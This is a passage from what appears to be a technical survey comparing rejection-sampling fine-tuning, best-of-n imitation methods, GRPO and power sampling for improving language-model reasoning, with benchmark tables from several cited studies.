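In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with GRPO, using 19,200 sampled responses. Updating the weights on a response takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as passing it through the network once, so each sampled response counts as about four generations, and T is about 77,000. A single answer from the trained model was right 77% of the time. Eight answers from the original model included a right one for 80% of a subset of the test puzzles, so with a perfect checker, best-of-8 would do about as well as the trained model. Training would then use less total compute than best-of-8 after about 11,000 questions. If it took 64 samples to match the trained model, training would use less after about 1,200 questions.

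This estimate leaves out tuning, which can take more compute than the final run. When Chaudhry tuned RFT on puzzles of mixed difficulty, the eight rejected settings used 22.1 GPU-hours, compared with 7.0 for three runs with the chosen setting. Developers also have to repeat the training whenever they change the reward or the starting model. Dai and Du point out that sampling methods can adapt to a new verifier without retraining the generator.

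Several methods reduce the computation needed for sampling. If a program can check answers, the system can stop at the first correct one. With a limit of eight attempts, this takes an average of 2.0 attempts when each has a 50% chance of being correct, and 6.7 when each has a 5% chance. If no program can check answers, the system can abandon weak candidates early. Generating the first quarter of 64 responses and finishing only the 16 most promising takes as much computation as generating 28 full responses. How well this works depends on how accurately the scores of partial responses predict the quality of the finished ones. If the scores had no predictive value, the result would be equivalent to ordinary best-of-16 but would still take the computation of 28 responses.

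The number of samples can also vary with the question. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, looked for the best n and temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is) for each of a set of mathematics problems. Easier problems did well with a low temperature and few samples, while harder ones needed a higher temperature and more samples.

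### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RFT has three steps:

1. Draw several responses to each training prompt from the reference model.
2. Score the responses and discard those that fail.
3. Train the network by supervised learning to give the remaining responses a higher probability.

When a response is simply right or wrong, the accepted responses are exact samples from the reference model conditioned on being right. This is also the distribution that the optimum of KL-penalised RL approaches as β falls to zero. If we call it π*, the average log probability that the network gives to accepted responses is

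E[log π(y)] = −KL(π*‖π) − H(π*)

where H(π*) is the entropy of π*. The network doesn't affect H(π*), so Dai and Du conclude that RFT minimises the forward KL.

In the version of the four-response example where C and D are correct, about 75% of the accepted responses are C and 25% are D. The reference model gives them an average log probability of −2.17. The highest possible average is −0.56, which the network reaches by returning C and D in those same proportions. The difference, 1.61 nats, is the forward KL at the start of training.

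RFT and KL-penalised RL with a small β therefore share a target, but RFT minimises the forward KL and RL minimises the reverse KL. RFT never trains on a wrong response, so the wrong responses A and B lose probability only because the correct responses C and D gain it. If the network can't fit the accepted responses without also raising the probability of some similar but wrong ones, nothing in the RFT data corrects this. An RL run would eventually sample those wrong responses and make them less likely.

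RL and RFT start out in the same direction. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward is E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], an average over the model's own samples in which only correct ones contribute. The first RFT update is proportional to the same average if every prompt gets the same number of samples. The methods then diverge because RL draws new samples from the updated model, while RFT keeps training on the old ones.

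Pooling the accepted responses also gives easy prompts more weight. With 192 draws per prompt, a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time supplies about 173 training examples, and one that it gets right 2% of the time supplies about 4. In Chaudhry's mixed set of 100 puzzles, the 34 that were hard for the model supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. A developer can even this out by capping the number of accepted responses kept per prompt. If the developer chooses them at random, the target for each prompt stays the same.

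The quality of the target depends on how well the filter rejects bad samples. On a yes-or-no question, a guess passes the filter half the time, and RFT then trains the model on it as if it were sound reasoning.

### Repeated rounds

Many versions of RFT repeat the three steps. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) can draw each round's samples from the current model and then trains that model further. STaR restarts training from the original model each round, and on difficult problems it includes the answer in the prompt so that the model can write reasoning that leads there. ReST, as Chaudhry describes it, starts each round with new samples from the latest model and trains on them by offline RL (reinforcement learning on a fixed set of data). A later version, ReST-EM, uses a right-or-wrong filter and ordinary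 fine-tuning.

Each round's target is a filtered version of the model that produced the samples, so the target can change between rounds. How much it changes depends on the filter. If the filter accepts every correct answer and the model fits the accepted answers exactly, a second round changes nothing, because every sample already passes.

By contrast, when a filter keeps the best of several samples, repeating it multiplies the effective number of samples. Best-of-4 applied to a model that imitates best-of-4 gives best-of-16, and a third round gives best-of-64. If response D in the four-response example is a falsehood that the reward model overrates, the true reward is 1.16 after one round, 0.85 after two and 0.08 after three. A developer who never draws more than four samples per prompt can therefore still overoptimise badly.

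Even with a right-or-wrong filter, repeated rounds can reduce the variety of answers by chance. Suppose each round keeps four right answers to a prompt, and the network copies their proportions exactly. In the example where C and D are right, the first round has a 32% chance of keeping no D, and then D never returns. The probability that two randomly sampled right answers differ starts at 37.5% and shrinks by a quarter per round on average, so after ten rounds it is about 2%. Real networks learn from many prompts at once and don't copy the proportions exactly, which should slow the loss.

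Repeating the sampling and training helps because real networks don't fit their target exactly in one round. An improved model may also solve some prompts for which the reference model produced no right answers, and those prompts then enter the training data.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

When the reward is a matter of degree, a developer can make the best-of-n distribution itself the target. BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of both KL divergences:

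(1 − α) KL(π_n‖π) + α KL(π‖π_n)

The forward part amounts to supervised learning on best-of-n samples. The reverse part amounts to KL-penalised RL with β = 1/(n − 1) and the reward log F(y), where F(y) is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than y. BOND estimates F(y) from a sample of responses to the same prompt.

On a summarisation task with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that weighting forward and reverse KL equally reduced both divergences. It also raised the rank of the model's summaries about as much as reverse KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone did.

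Imitating best-of-n directly is difficult when n is large. Each sample for the forward part takes n draws, and the target depends on F raised to the power n − 1, which magnifies small errors in the estimate of F. If F is 0.95 but is estimated as 0.90, a response seems about 5% less likely than it should under best-of-2, but about 200 times less likely under best-of-100. BOND can avoid this by training in stages that each use a small n. Each stage imitates best-of-n sampling from an "anchor", a recent version of the model being trained.

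The practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2 and makes the anchor a running average of the model's weights. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the anchor and one from the current model. It trains the model on the better anchor response. It also gives the current model's response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A response of median quality (F = 1/2) scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = −log 2, which equals log F.

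With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, did at any of four values of β. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose β in advance. But the reward and the KL divergence both keep rising during training, so developers still have to decide when to stop.

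Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only the reverse KL to the best-of-n distribution, using PPO. They also derive a simpler objective that is a lower bound on theirs:

(n − 1) E[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π0)

Here F⁻ counts only reference responses that score strictly lower. In this method, n is a number in the formula, so raising it doesn't require more samples. The main extra work is estimating F⁻ before training. In a test with 5,000 prompts, the estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. Even 32 samples per prompt gave competitive results, and drawing them took 10 minutes on one GPU.

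BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, combines supervised learning on the best of n samples with a comparison between the best and the worst. In the continuous case, the log density ratio of best-of-n to the reference model is higher for the best of n draws than for the worst, by an average of

(n − 1) × [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)]

BoNBoN trains the network so that its log ratios for the best and worst of n samples differ by 5.5 when n = 4 and by 18.1 when n = 8.

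Amini and colleagues compared these methods on a small model that writes film reviews, with a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward. They trained the model at many regularisation strengths and identified the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. The table gives each method's share of these runs in percent, first with reward measured by win rate and then by average score.

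| Method | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50 | 50 |
| DPO | 42 | 10 |
| PPO | 4 | 33 |
| BoNBoN | 4 | 7 |

A method that imitates best-of-n should do well on win rate, since best-of-n is nearly optimal for that measure. π*, the exact optimum of PPO's objective, would have a higher average score than any other policy at the same KL divergence, so the PPO runs must often have fallen short of it. Best-of-n sampling did better than all four training methods. Supervised learning on best-of-n samples alone gave a poor tradeoff between reward and KL divergence.

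Amini and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. Imitating best-of-100 gave clearly better summaries than ordinary PPO at low temperatures and similar ones at high temperatures. Actual best-of-100 sampling again scored highest.

### Training a model for use with best-of-n

A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n can train the model to do well with n attempts instead of one. Suppose one model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the others, while a second model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model is better with one attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect checker, it still solves 60% of problems, but the second solves practically all of them.

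Chow and colleagues change the training objective so that it measures the response selected by best-of-n, not a typical response. For right-or-wrong rewards and a perfect checker, the effect is easy to calculate. If one attempt is right with probability p, best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the slope of this with respect to p is

n(1 − p)^(n−1)

At n = 32, the slope is 23 when p is 1% and 0.00000001 when p is 50%. One right answer in 32 attempts counts as success, so the objective puts almost all the weight on problems the model rarely solves.

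With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this kind of training raised best-of-32 accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. The gap between 30.8% and 67.0% means that the model often wrote a correct answer that the verifier did not select, so a better verifier could have improved the results far more than the training did.

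### Alternating RFT with reinforcement learning

Developers also use RFT and RL one after the other. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, describes a model for robots and other physical agents that activates about 3 billion parameters per token. Its developers first trained a model with GRPO to reason about physical tasks. They then sampled four answers from that model for each question in a large set, and kept an answer only if it was correct and a language model judged its reasoning sound. They also favoured questions where the four samples agreed. This produced about a million examples.

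The developers trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples and ordinary question-and-answer data, then applied RL again. In this last stage, they trained two models and merged their weights. One specialised in tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and the other mainly in tasks with right-or-wrong rewards.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives two reasons for using RFT between the RL stages. Producing reasoning at scale with RL takes a lot of compute, and continuing from the RL model would carry over its narrow range of outputs. Starting from a fresh copy avoids inheriting the RL model's weights, but RFT still trains the copy on a filtered set of that model's answers. Favouring questions on which all four samples agree probably also removes some hard questions that the model answered correctly only once.

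### RAFT compared with GRPO and PPO

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with several RL algorithms on mathematics. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000 and sampled four responses to each from the current model. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three benchmarks, based on 16 samples per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
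| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training reuses each batch of samples for several updates, so the later updates use slightly old samples. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It also stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit. With both changes, RAFT++ came within 1 point of GRPO on both models, although it trained only on correct answers. The weighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

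RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy also fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help keep the model exploring. When they raised the limit on how much token probabilities could increase, the entropy was steadier and later results improved.

They then looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. Using the Llama model, they removed or added one feature at a time. Dropping prompts for which all four responses were wrong gave the largest improvement. Neither dropping prompts for which all four were right nor dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group helped much. A version of REINFORCE that dropped both kinds of prompt scored 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5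 on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO.

Prompts with only wrong answers could do harm by adding noise to training. If every response to a prompt is wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of whichever four it draws. Over many draws these changes cancel out, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so they don't improve the model.

But one result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward already gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, yet the version that made only this subtraction increased the KL divergence without increasing the reward. Dropping prompts must therefore have had another effect too, possibly giving the remaining responses more weight in each update.

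### GRPO compared with tuned RFT

Chaudhry found a much larger gap. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to apply a series of steps to a range of whole numbers, such as keeping the even ones, squaring them and reporting the median. The experiment used three sets of training prompts:

- 100 easy puzzles
- 100 puzzles of mixed difficulty
- a curated set of the 73 mixed puzzles that the starting model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts

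RFT drew 192 responses per puzzle from the starting model in a single round, then trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty, drawing eight responses to each of eight puzzles per step. Both methods had 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry tried nine settings of RFT for each set of prompts but only one GRPO recipe, so poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain the gap.

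The table gives accuracy in percent on 300 new puzzles. In the first column of results, the model always picked its most likely next token. In the second, it sampled its answers at random.

| Model | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 |
| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 |
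| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 |

On the main measure, in which the model always chose the most likely next token, GRPO led RFT by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. GRPO's responses were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a wrong answer. Counting every cut-off RFT response as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong still left GRPO at least 6 points ahead. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a set of harder puzzles because too many GRPO responses were cut off.

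Most of GRPO's gains were on hard puzzles. The starting model solved 29% of the hardest third of the test, the RFT models solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models solved between 41% and 58%.

RFT did improve accuracy under random sampling, but perhaps not by improving the reasoning. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward any complete response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. This raised accuracy under random sampling to 60.3%, higher than any version of RFT achieved. Rewarding responses at random lowered accuracy to 33.6%.

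Training with RFT didn't always take less compute than GRPO either. On the easy set, the three final RFT runs took 21.3 GPU-hours and the three GRPO runs took 15.5, because RFT made eight passes through a large number of accepted responses. On the mixed set, the final RFT runs took 7.0 GPU-hours and the GRPO runs took 27.1. The RFT figures exclude the compute used to draw the samples.

### Negative examples, fresh samples and prompt filtering

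GRPO differs from one-round RFT in at least three ways: it uses wrong answers, draws fresh samples from the current model, and ignores prompts whose samples are all right or all wrong. Chaudhry tested the effect of prompt filtering by comparing the curated and mixed sets. RFT did 2.7 points worse on the curated set, although Chaudhry had predicted before training that curation would close most of the gap between RFT and GRPO. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change the result by 2.3 points, so curation may have made no real difference.

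RFT had little to gain from this filter, because prompts with no right answers already supply no training examples. Curation also removed 20 hard puzzles that the model had failed in all eight of its first attempts, although with 192 attempts it had found right answers to at least 15 of them. GRPO does its own filtering during training. On the mixed set, the share of its groups that gave no training signal rose from a little over a quarter at the start to about two-thirds by the end.

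Iterated RFT tested the effect of fresh samples. It ran three rounds of 64 draws per curated puzzle, and the second and third rounds sampled from the latest model. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The estimate is rough because the improvement isn't much larger than the difference between machines. Some of the improvement may also come from training on more examples than one-round RFT did. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 refreshes instead of three, its larger number of samples on this set, its higher learning rate or its weighting of responses.

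The weighting alone could matter a good deal for hard puzzles. GRPO weights each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is right, it gets a weight of 2.65, whereas if seven are right, each of them gets 0.38. RFT gives every right answer the same weight. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, however, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

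Those experiments provide a closer test of the effect of training on wrong answers, because RAFT++ and GRPO both sampled from the current model and ignored prompts with only wrong answers. Their results differed by less than 1 point. The comparison still doesn't completely isolate that effect, because RAFT++ continues to train on prompts that the model gets right every time, while GRPO gets no signal from them. This difference could also explain why the entropy of RAFT++ fell faster.

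In 2025, Xinyu Zhu and colleagues separated the effects of right and wrong answers more directly. According to Chaudhry's summary, training only on right answers improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved within many attempts. Training only against wrong answers often matched GRPO.

Sample freshness could explain why Xiong and colleagues found a small gap and Chaudhry found a large one. When every update uses a new sample, training on right answers alone follows the gradient of expected reward, and using wrong answers mainly reduces noise. Training on old samples instead makes the network fit a fixed set of responses more and more closely. But Xiong and colleagues also had thousands of times as many training problems as Chaudhry, and a model trained on only 100 puzzles may memorise their solutions. Running RAFT++ on Chaudhry's puzzles, with new samples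 at every step, would help to separate these explanations.

### One attempt and many attempts

Chaudhry also measured pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, on the first 100 test puzzles. The starting model scored 98.0%. The RFT models scored between 94.0% and 96.3%, iterated RFT scored 96.7%, and the GRPO models scored between 95.7% and 96.7%. With only 100 puzzles, these differences could easily be due to chance. GRPO made correct answers much more common without increasing the number of puzzles the model solved within 64 attempts, although a starting score of 98% left almost no room for an increase.

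## Whether sampling from the untrained model can match reinforcement learning on reasoning

According to the sharpening hypothesis, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mainly concentrates probability on answers the reference model could already give. If so, a good enough sampling method should find the same answers without training. Chaudhry's pass@64 results fit the hypothesis, but the puzzles in that experiment were too easy to test it.

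A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, so asking whether the untrained model could already give a correct answer only makes sense with a limit on the number of attempts. Most studies therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, before and after training.

### The pass@k evidence

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before reinforcement learning (the reference models) and after it on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the reference models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva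 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter reference model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The reference model and the trained model had each solved 25 of them. The reference model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

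The formula for π* doesn't predict this crossover. With right-or-wrong rewards, π* multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/β) on every problem, so its pass@k is at least as high as the reference model's at every k. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@128 is 72%. At β = 0.2, π* solves it 60% of the time, and almost always within 128 attempts. The trained models must therefore have lost right answers that π* would have kept. Small groups of samples are a likely cause, because a group of eight contains a right answer to this problem only 8% of the time, while updates from other problems change the same network.

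Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't prevent reinforcement learning from lowering pass@k at large k. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

### Problems the reference model doesn't solve

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, and got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training runs to formatting, but finds that longer runs modestly improve reasoning itself.

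Other studies find larger gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), followed problems that the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. Chance produces some movement in both directions. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. But chance can't easily explain why restricting training to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the reference model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum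 can go beyond the reference model.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, provides the clearest case of sampling failing to match reinforcement learning. It tested models on 80 held-out problems at five levels of difficulty. On the hardest problems, the reference model almost never produced a complete solution, even in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning reliably did so within 16. RFT improved faster at first, but then levelled off and was overtaken by reinforcement learning.

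Two further results do not settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model something new. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its reference model did with 16, and concludes that training taught it something new. Sharpening alone could produce this result. For example, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@16 of 56%, and raising its success rate to 50% gives a pass@2 of 75%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that sharpening happens when supervised training has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. But Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, and in some of their tests the base model needed far more than 32 attempts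 to overtake the trained one.

The target π* can solve problems that the reference model almost never solves. If the reference model gives a right answer with a probability of one in a million, π* at β = 0.05 gives it 99.8% of the time. Rejection sampling from the reference model would need about a million draws to find that answer, which may be impractical even though the reference model defines the target. Training might find it sooner if practice on easier problems makes the right answer to the harder one more likely.

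### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the sharpening hypothesis by sharpening the reference model directly, with no reward. Their target is the power distribution:

π_α(y) ∝ π0(y)^α, with α > 1

This is Wang and colleagues' tempered distribution without the reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) point out in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that it is also the optimum of KL-penalised RL when the reward is the model's own log probability, suitably scaled.

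Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which raises the probabilities of each token to the power α separately and rescales them before choosing the next one. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that is asked for 2 + 2. It starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. After planning it is right 95% of the time, and after guessing 55%. With α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, the probabilities are:

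| Response | Reference model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, right | 0.38 | 0.165 | 0.548 |
| Plan, wrong | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Guess, right | 0.33 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| Guess, wrong | 0.27 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| Total right | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

At low temperature, the first step depends only on 0.4⁴ for planning and 0.6⁴ for guessing, so the model guesses 84% of the time. The power distribution multiplies each of these values by the sum of the fourth powers of the probabilities of the possible continuations. That sum is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.81 after planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.13 after guessing, which makes planning the more likely first step.

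Power sampling can only improve reasoning if likely responses tend to be right. The power distribution favours planning because planning leads to a confident answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the four-response example, the most likely response, A, is also the worst, so setting α = 4 raises its probability to 88% and lowers the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.13.

### Results against GRPO

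Karan and Du sampled from the power distribution with Metropolis-Hastings, working through each response in blocks of 192 tokens. They compared the results with those of models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table gives accuracy in percent for a single answer.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
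|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
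| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models, and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models hadn't been trained on. It also kept more variety. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every tested k above 1.

For all three models, lowering the temperature to 0.25 was enough to give more than 60% of power sampling's improvement on MATH500. We can learn little about reinforcement learning from the Phi comparison, because GRPO raised that model's MATH500 score by only 0.6 points. The programming scores depend heavily on how the models are tested. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 64.0% on HumanEval, almost twice the score in the table and higher than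 the GRPO model's.

Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The increase in waiting time can be larger, because each step has to finish before the next begins. Azizi and colleagues measured a 16- to 28-fold increase in waiting time on MATH500.

### Faster versions

Three papers from 2026 reduce the waiting time:

- Ji and colleagues estimate the correction for each possible continuation by generating a few short futures from it. They consider eight candidates at a time, with eight futures each.
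- Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo with 64 candidates, which one GPU can extend side by side.
- Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep Metropolis-Hastings but skip blocks where the model is confident, and rewrite mostly from points where it is unsure.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent and each paper's largest speed-up over Metropolis-Hastings power sampling.

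| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 70.6 | 74.8 | – |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.8 | about 10 times |
| Azizi and colleagues | 71.5 | 76.1 | 17.6 times |
| Guo and colleagues | 71.2 | 75.8 | 12.6 times |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 78.5 | – |

One percentage point on MATH500 is five problems, so the samplers' accuracies are close. Guo and colleagues report the best of four settings, which favours their method. However, their improvement on MATH500 persisted across eight repeated runs. Their 12.6-fold speed-up was on HumanEval, and the largest on MATH500 was 8.5-fold.

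Power-SMC takes only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it uses more computation than that suggests because it extends 64 candidates to produce one answer. Simpler methods are competitive when given that much computation. Ji and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, higher than every power sampler in the table and slightly higher than GRPO. The vote did less well with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 67.0%.

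Ji and colleagues also applied their sampler to a 32-billion-parameter model, where it scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 68.2% for low-temperature sampling. On a model already trained with GRPO, the sampler added only 1 point.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues argue that these samplers improve accuracy without getting close to their target distribution. With 64 candidates, Power-SMC's weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the candidates were worth only about eight independent samples. By the end of a response, the surviving candidates came from six distinct beginnings. Metropolis-Hastings at α = 4 accepted proposals almost entirely on the basis of higher likelihood, so it behaved like a search for the most probable text.

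If so, a cruder search should do about as well. They generated 16 responses at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. This search scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. Ordinary best-of-n, ranking responses by average log probability per token, reached 67.2%. On GPQA, best-of-n was slightly ahead of Power-SMC for all three models they tested.

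They also trained networks to match the power distribution directly. For an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best scores, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% for Power-SMC. For Phi-3.5-mini, it scored lower than Power-SMC on MATH500. For the plain Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed to very short answers because short texts have higher total probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 10-token response is about 13,000 times as likely as a particular 100-token one, and raising both probabilities to the power α = 4 increases that ratio to about 3 × 10^16.

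This looks like overoptimisation, with the log probability as the proxy reward. A moderate search improves the reasoning, but optimising the proxy more faithfully leads to responses that score highly without being better reasoned. The best α also varies between questions. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the effect of raising α depends on how differently the model scores its right and wrong responses, and gets better results by adjusting α for each question.

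### What training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the original power sampler on newer models and harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems from the AIME competition, using 30 from each year. They also trained and tested Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy in percent. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely next token.

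| Model and test | Sampling at 0.6 | Greedy | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2024 | 10.00 | 11.11 | 10.00 | 18.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 22.92 |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH500 and didn't meaningfully beat greedy decoding on AIME. The AIME sets are small (13.33% is four problems out of 30), but GRPO's lead is much larger than the differences among the other methods. Power sampling also damaged some long responses. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

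To find out what training had added, Zhang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter reference model and its trained version on the same text. They used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the reference model's, and sampled from the reference model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this raised accuracy across the 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

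Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model's responses usually begin with "Alright", and forcing the reference model to start this way raised its accuracy to 13.23%. The later replacements, most of which were ordinary changes of wording, added another 5.2 points. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, but forcing the reference model to write it at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy to 4.48%.

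Zhang and colleagues conclude that training introduces a few decisions that the reference model would not make on its own, though 4% of a typical 6,200-token response is still about 250 tokens. Their result helps explain why sharpening falls short on AIME. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token differs from the reference model's, and sharpening generally makes the reference model's most likely token even more likely. The result also fits Karan and Du's observation that GRPO's responses have high average probabilities under the reference model, since the two models agree on the other 96% of tokens.

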